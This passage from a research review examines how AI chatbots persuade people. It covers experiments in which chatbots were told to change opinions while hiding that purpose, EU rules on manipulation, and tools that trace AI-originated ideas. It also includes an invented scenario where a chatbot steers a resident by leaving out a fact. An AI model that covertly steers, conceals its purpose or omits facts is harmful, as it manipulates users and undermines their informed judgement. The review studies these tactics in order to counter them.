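The third group's card also included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and explained that the chatbot had instructions not to mention its purpose. It quoted those instructions and described the method: "To persuade you, the chatbot will present facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions." During the chat, this group's banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

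The table shows the average change in support and the researchers' estimates of three other responses, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Aware that it was trying to persuade them | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Argued against it in their heads | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
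| Thought it tried to manipulate them | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |

After adjusting for people's first ratings, the researchers estimated that the AI label changed the shift by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. They had decided in advance to treat anything within 3.7 points either way as practically no difference.

Adding the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26) and by 6.77 points compared with no notice (4.36 to 9.19). The second interval corresponds to removing between about a third and three-quarters of the chatbot's effect. The estimates show a reduction for all 60 policies, but the statistical method makes such a uniform result more likely because it pulls each policy's estimate towards the average.

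Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because 98% of the group without a notice also knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of that group even misremembered seeing a label. The obviousness of the AI can't be the whole explanation, however, because in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment the label was new information to most people and still made no detectable difference.

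The intent disclosure described the chatbot's purpose, its method and the instruction to conceal, and the researchers note that they cannot separate the effects of the three. Participants may have reacted mainly to the secrecy. An honest campaign would not tell its chatbot to hide its purpose, so its notice might protect people less. Testing the same card without the sentence about concealment would show how much that sentence matters.

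The researchers also warn that the effect may fade as people see such notices repeatedly. Each participant saw the notice for one conversation, on a page they could not leave for ten seconds. Even so, only 79.1% remembered the intent disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that it reduced the shift among those people by about 8.6 points, assuming it had no effect on anyone else. In ordinary use, more people would probably click past the notice, while others might read it and decline to chat. The notice also depends on the campaign describing its purpose truthfully, so the researchers recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

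Some of the reduction may have been in what people reported rather than what they thought. Participants answered the same three questions about the policy before and after the chat, and someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not want to show that it did.

### Recognising persuasion without resisting it

The researchers measured awareness of persuasion by asking participants how much they agreed that the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion, that they were aware of this while chatting, and that they could tell which strategies it was using. The intent disclosure raised agreement by 0.71 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The AI label had no significant effect.

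Participants could agree with the first statement just by remembering the card, as shoppers in Werner and colleagues' bookselling experiment could by remembering their instructions. Every chatbot was also trying to persuade, so the study could not count false alarms. Researchers could count them by showing the same notice to people who then talk to an even-handed chatbot.

The statements also concern what the chatbot was trying to do, not whether it succeeded. The survey had described the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who saw no notice already scored above the middle of the awareness scale on average, yet their support rose by 12.6 points. Recognising an attempt to persuade is therefore compatible with a large change of opinion.

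In the Princeton bookshop, "Sponsored" labels helped more shoppers notice bias but did not clearly reduce sales of the promoted books.

It is still unknown whether a notice about intent would help people remember, a week later, which arguments came from the chatbot. Knowing that a chatbot was pushing one side might make its arguments more distinctive and so easier to trace back to it. But the notice led people to argue more with the chatbot in their heads. If they look for flaws in an argument and find none, they could become more likely to claim it as their own, as people did after improving an idea in Stark and Perfect's experiments.

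### The cost to sound arguments

All three groups talked to the same chatbot, so disclosing the persuasive intent presumably weakened its accurate points as well as its bad ones. The researchers did not vary argument quality, so they can't show whether people discounted bad arguments more.

People told that the chatbot intended to persuade them showed some signs of engaging with what it wrote. They wrote slightly more messages, and 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of people without a notice. The disclosure would improve people's judgement if they objected only to weak arguments, but if they trusted everything less, a true and useful message would lose as much influence as a misleading one. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving people sound or flawed arguments for the same policy, with and without the disclosure.

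Even a label that discloses only AI authorship may weaken sound messages in some settings. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The evidence is mixed, though, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites work by Boissin and colleagues that found such conversations about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

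Disclosing intent would also hurt the reputation of honest campaigns. On seven-point scales, people who saw the intent disclosure rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label, and supported penalties against the campaign 0.35 points more strongly. A health agency that disclosed its purpose would risk the same reaction, which a dishonest campaign could avoid by disclosing nothing.

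A smaller shift isn't necessarily better. If an even-handed conversation about a policy would also have raised support by 12 points, people who moved by only 6 gave the evidence too little weight. If it would not have raised support at all, they still moved too far. The experiment had no even-handed chatbot, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

### European rules in December 2026

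The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and disclosure in separate articles. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers systems that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the law firm Steptoe notes that a July 2026 law amending the Act did not suspend it.

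To enforce this ban, a regulator would need evidence of what people would otherwise have decided. A randomised comparison with an even-handed system could provide that evidence for a group, but not for an individual. The ban also requires significant harm, which probably excludes much ordinary persuasion, such as turning someone against a street plan.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies must design the AI systems they provide so that people learn when they are interacting with an AI. The law firm Covington adds that this information must be clear and reach people by the first interaction. A label tells people least when the use of AI is obvious from the context, and those cases are exempt, as Glenbrook's *European Commission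 Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains.

Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Organisations that use AI must tell people about deepfakes, and about AI-generated text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add the marks. The marking duty now applies to those older systems as well.

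Neither article imposes a general duty to tell users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, or on whose behalf. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to be labelled and name their sponsor, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out that this regulation does not govern chatbots. If the owner of the car park ran the resident's chatbot, he could satisfy Article 50 by telling her that she was talking to an AI.

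## Authorship records and written justification

The resident could learn from a notice that her chatbot works for the owner of the car park, but not which of her arguments came from the chatbot. She could learn that from a record made during the conversation, even ten days later. Several writing tools now keep such records, which are fairly good at showing who wrote the words but worse at showing who had the ideas. Another approach is to make people write down why they accept or reject each AI suggestion. In a recent trial, this led students to accept fewer bad suggestions.

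### Colouring the AI's contributions

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a text editor with GPT-4 built in. The editor stores every prompt and response and arranges them on a timeline beside the text. When a writer pastes part of a response, the editor colours it orange, links it to the prompt and updates a pie chart of how much the AI has written. If she rewords the passage, the orange disappears and the new words count as hers. She can then choose to mark them green, for "AI-influenced". The researchers tried to find influenced text automatically, for example by measuring how closely it resembled the AI's responses, but dropped the idea because the methods were unreliable.

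Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with a chat window. The AI's words made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others. The writers said they would be more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name (4.9 versus 3.4 out of 7), but that difference is imprecise because there were so few of them.

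Writers asked the AI for new content about as often with HaLLMark as without (6.3 and 5.7 prompts per story), so the smaller share of AI text does not show that they took fewer ideas from it. One said that watching the highlighting and the pie chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Rewording removes the colour but can leave the idea. The result is then a chatbot's idea in the user's own sentence, the combination whose origin Zindulka and colleagues' participants remembered worst. HaLLMark could therefore make an idea's source harder to remember unless the writer uses the green label, which writers applied to 3% of their text.

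Zindulka and colleagues point out that HaLLMark's design did not take memory into account. They also describe a tool that marks ideas instead of passages, a mind map for designers presented in *IdeationWeb* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Human and AI ideas on the map differ only in colour. The paper's user study found that the tool improved collaboration and creativity, but these results don't show whether designers would remember whose idea was whose once the colours were gone.

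### A letter the user typed herself

The following exchange is invented. The resident is writing to the council and asks a chatbot what people tend to overlook when a town closes a street. It answers that many shops have no back entrance, so delivery vans would have nowhere to stop. She asks whether small shops get many deliveries, and it answers that a greengrocer may need one every morning. She closes the chat and types her letter:

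"I have shopped on this street for twenty years. Our shops depend on their deliveries. If you close the street, the vans will have nowhere to stop. Please reject the plan."

The resident typed every sentence of the letter, but its central claim came from the chatbot. HaLLMark would count the letter as entirely hers unless she chose to mark part of it green. *Humanly* (2026) presents a writing platform that logs how a text was produced and can distinguish typing by hand from automated typing, but that check would not help here because she typed the letter by hand.

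The table compares what an auditor could learn from the highlighting and from a log of the whole session.

| What the chatbot did | Highlighting in the text | Log of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a sentence that she pasted | Shows it | Shows it |
| Gave her an idea that she put in her own words | Shows it only if she labels it | Shows it |
| Suggested a sentence that she read and rejected | Does not show it | Shows it if the software logs rejected suggestions |
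| Asked a question that led her to the idea | Does not show it | Shows the question but not its effect |
| Left out a fact that would have changed her mind | Does not show it | Does not show it |

The last row could matter most. Suppose the plan lets vans in until ten each morning, and the chatbot never mentioned this. The omission may have done more to turn her against the plan than anything the chatbot wrote, but an auditor could read the whole log without noticing it. To find it, the auditor would have to read the plan or see what an even-handed chatbot tells people about the plan.

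A log also records only what happens in the software that keeps it. *Humanly* records AI help given inside its own platform, and *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that many such tools work only in their own editor. If the resident uses her phone to ask an AI about the plan and then writes the letter on her laptop, the editor's log will show no AI help.

Even people who see a full replay may not mind what it shows. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed could see that they had moved away from their original neutral position but said "I was fine with it". The writer may have been right, but a record can correct a mistake about where an idea came from without changing the person's opinion.

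### Tracing ideas instead of words

According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), software seldom records who contributed what to a goal that a user and an AI shaped together. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) try to recover this information from chat logs. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to break a task into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and to find who introduced each one. It also looks for indirect influence, such as when a user adds a requirement in response to the AI's question or draft.

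CoTrace would probably attribute the point about deliveries to the chatbot, and might also detect a leading question. But it infers a message's influence on a user from the content and order of the messages, so it cannot establish what the user would have thought of without that message.

Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with a chatbot, rate each side's contribution from 1 to 5, and rate it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Participants lowered their ratings of their own share in carrying out the work by 1.8 points. Their ratings of how much the chatbot had shaped the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points up or down, but the average rating fell by only 0.4, so some people must have raised their ratings while others lowered them. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new.

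These changes don't show that the second ratings were more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores CoTrace displayed. Nobody reread the plain chat log for comparison, so a second look alone might have changed some ratings. People can also draw different conclusions from the same record. When two graduate students used the tool to review another student's chats for an assignment, one gave the student a zero and the other kept the original mark of 100.

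Without a log, an auditor has only the finished text. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on outlines of about 840,000 web documents, which they had paraphrased to remove the original wording. To test it, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories as AI ideas, while Pangram 4, a detector that judges wording, flagged 8%. IdeaLens wrongly flagged 0.01% of 10,000 ordinary web pages from before ChatGPT. The researchers did not have the same people write stories from their own outlines, which would have been a closer check for false alarms.

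The resident's letter would be a much harder case. Its author borrowed one idea, not a whole plot, and IdeaLens is weaker on short texts and on documents that mix human and AI ideas. The stories it missed generally followed their outlines but added new events or details, so developing an AI's idea may help to hide it. The detector also recognises ideas that are typical of AI, which doesn't establish where a particular person got one, since plenty of people would think of deliveries unaided. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar limit for research proposals. Those that people developed with an AI differed on average from those they developed with another person, but the two kinds overlapped too much to classify a single proposal reliably.

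### Giving a reason for every decision

A record is useful only if someone consults it, and people who feel sure they remember where their ideas came from have little reason to. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study tended to overestimate how well they remembered this. Requiring people to write down a reason for a decision makes them pause when they make it.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes drafting a proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones were a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results and an unsuitable structure.

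The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and write a brief reason each time. One student in the second group did not finish.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions. In a statistical model, their odds of accepting a flawed suggestion were 73% lower (an odds ratio of 0.27). The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance, as could the difference in how many students accepted everything (p = 0.068). But the requirement clearly affected acceptance of flawed suggestions more than sound ones, so students had not simply become warier of the AI.

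A third group of 66 students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% of those who finished did so. This is almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one, so making separate decisions did not seem to help by itself.

It is less clear why giving reasons helped. It may have helped because it took longer, or because being asked for a reason hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues propose giving a comparison group a writing task of the same length that involves no evaluation. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models normally produce, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. The exercise was ungraded, and the researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were any better.

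### Scrutiny or commitment

In experiments on choice blindness, people who accept a false record of their own answer can produce convincing reasons for it, and defending the answer may move their opinion further towards it. Written justifications carry a similar risk, since students might accept a suggestion because it is easy, invent a reason for it and then believe that reason.

The trial is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because a requirement that only produced excuses would not have made students reject more of the flawed suggestions. But the students still accepted 41% of them, often for thin reasons such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some repeated the benefits the AI had promised. Some reasons for rejecting suggestions were also weak. Of the students who turned down the dubious theory, 24 objected that it contradicted or did not fit their hypothesis,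 and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 students questioned whether it was true.

Both effects could occur in the same group, as may have happened when people in the Swedish surveys had to explain their altered answers. Requiring a justification could lead people to reject more bad suggestions while strengthening their belief in the ones they keep. The trial could not detect this because it measured only what students accepted.

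The requirement may also work best while people know the suggestion is not theirs. Many of Trouche and colleagues' participants rejected their own bad arguments once they thought a stranger had written them. The students knew the suggestions came from an AI. By the time the resident writes her letter, she may think the point about deliveries is hers, and asking her to justify it could only give her more practice in defending it. Justifying an idea also resembles improving it, and improving an idea makes people more likely to claim it later.

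Tao and colleagues mention that some instructors in Australia now require a "decision log", in which students justify each use of AI output in 50 to 75 words. An auditor can learn from such a log what a student accepted and what reason she wrote, but not whether she accepted it for that reason.

### A test of both belief and source

To find out whether an authorship record protects people, an experimenter would have to randomly assign them to a steering or an even-handed chatbot, give half of each group a record, and later test both what they believe and where they think their arguments came from. Researchers have used these methods separately, but no known study has combined them.

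Participants would first rate a policy, such as the street plan, from 0 to 100, then discuss it with their chatbot and write a letter in their own words. The screen would show half of them who had first raised each argument. A week later, a seemingly unrelated survey would ask for everyone's opinion of the policy. Participants would then see a list of arguments in a few neutral words each, including some that nobody had raised, and say where each had come from without consulting the record. The software would log both groups' conversations so that the researchers could check these answers.

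Write S and E for the average final ratings after the steering and even-handed conversations, with a subscript 1 for people who had the record and 0 for people who did not. If the chatbot steers people towards higher ratings, the record reduces its influence by

(S₀ − E₀) − (S₁ − E₁)

Suppose steering raises ratings by 12 points without a record and 6 points with one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting this 6-point difference.

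Testing both belief and source would distinguish outcomes that look the same when researchers measure only one. If people with the record named the sources correctly but changed their views as much as people without it, mistaking the chatbot's arguments for their own probably wasn't what persuaded people. If the record also lowered ratings after an even-handed conversation that favoured the policy on its merits, people might be discounting anything marked as coming from an AI, including good arguments.

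Asking half of each group to write down their reasons would test the worry that doing so commits people to a position. If writing reasons promotes scrutiny, people who do it should move less towards the steering chatbot's position than those who don't. If it mainly commits people, they should move further and claim more of the chatbot's arguments as their own.
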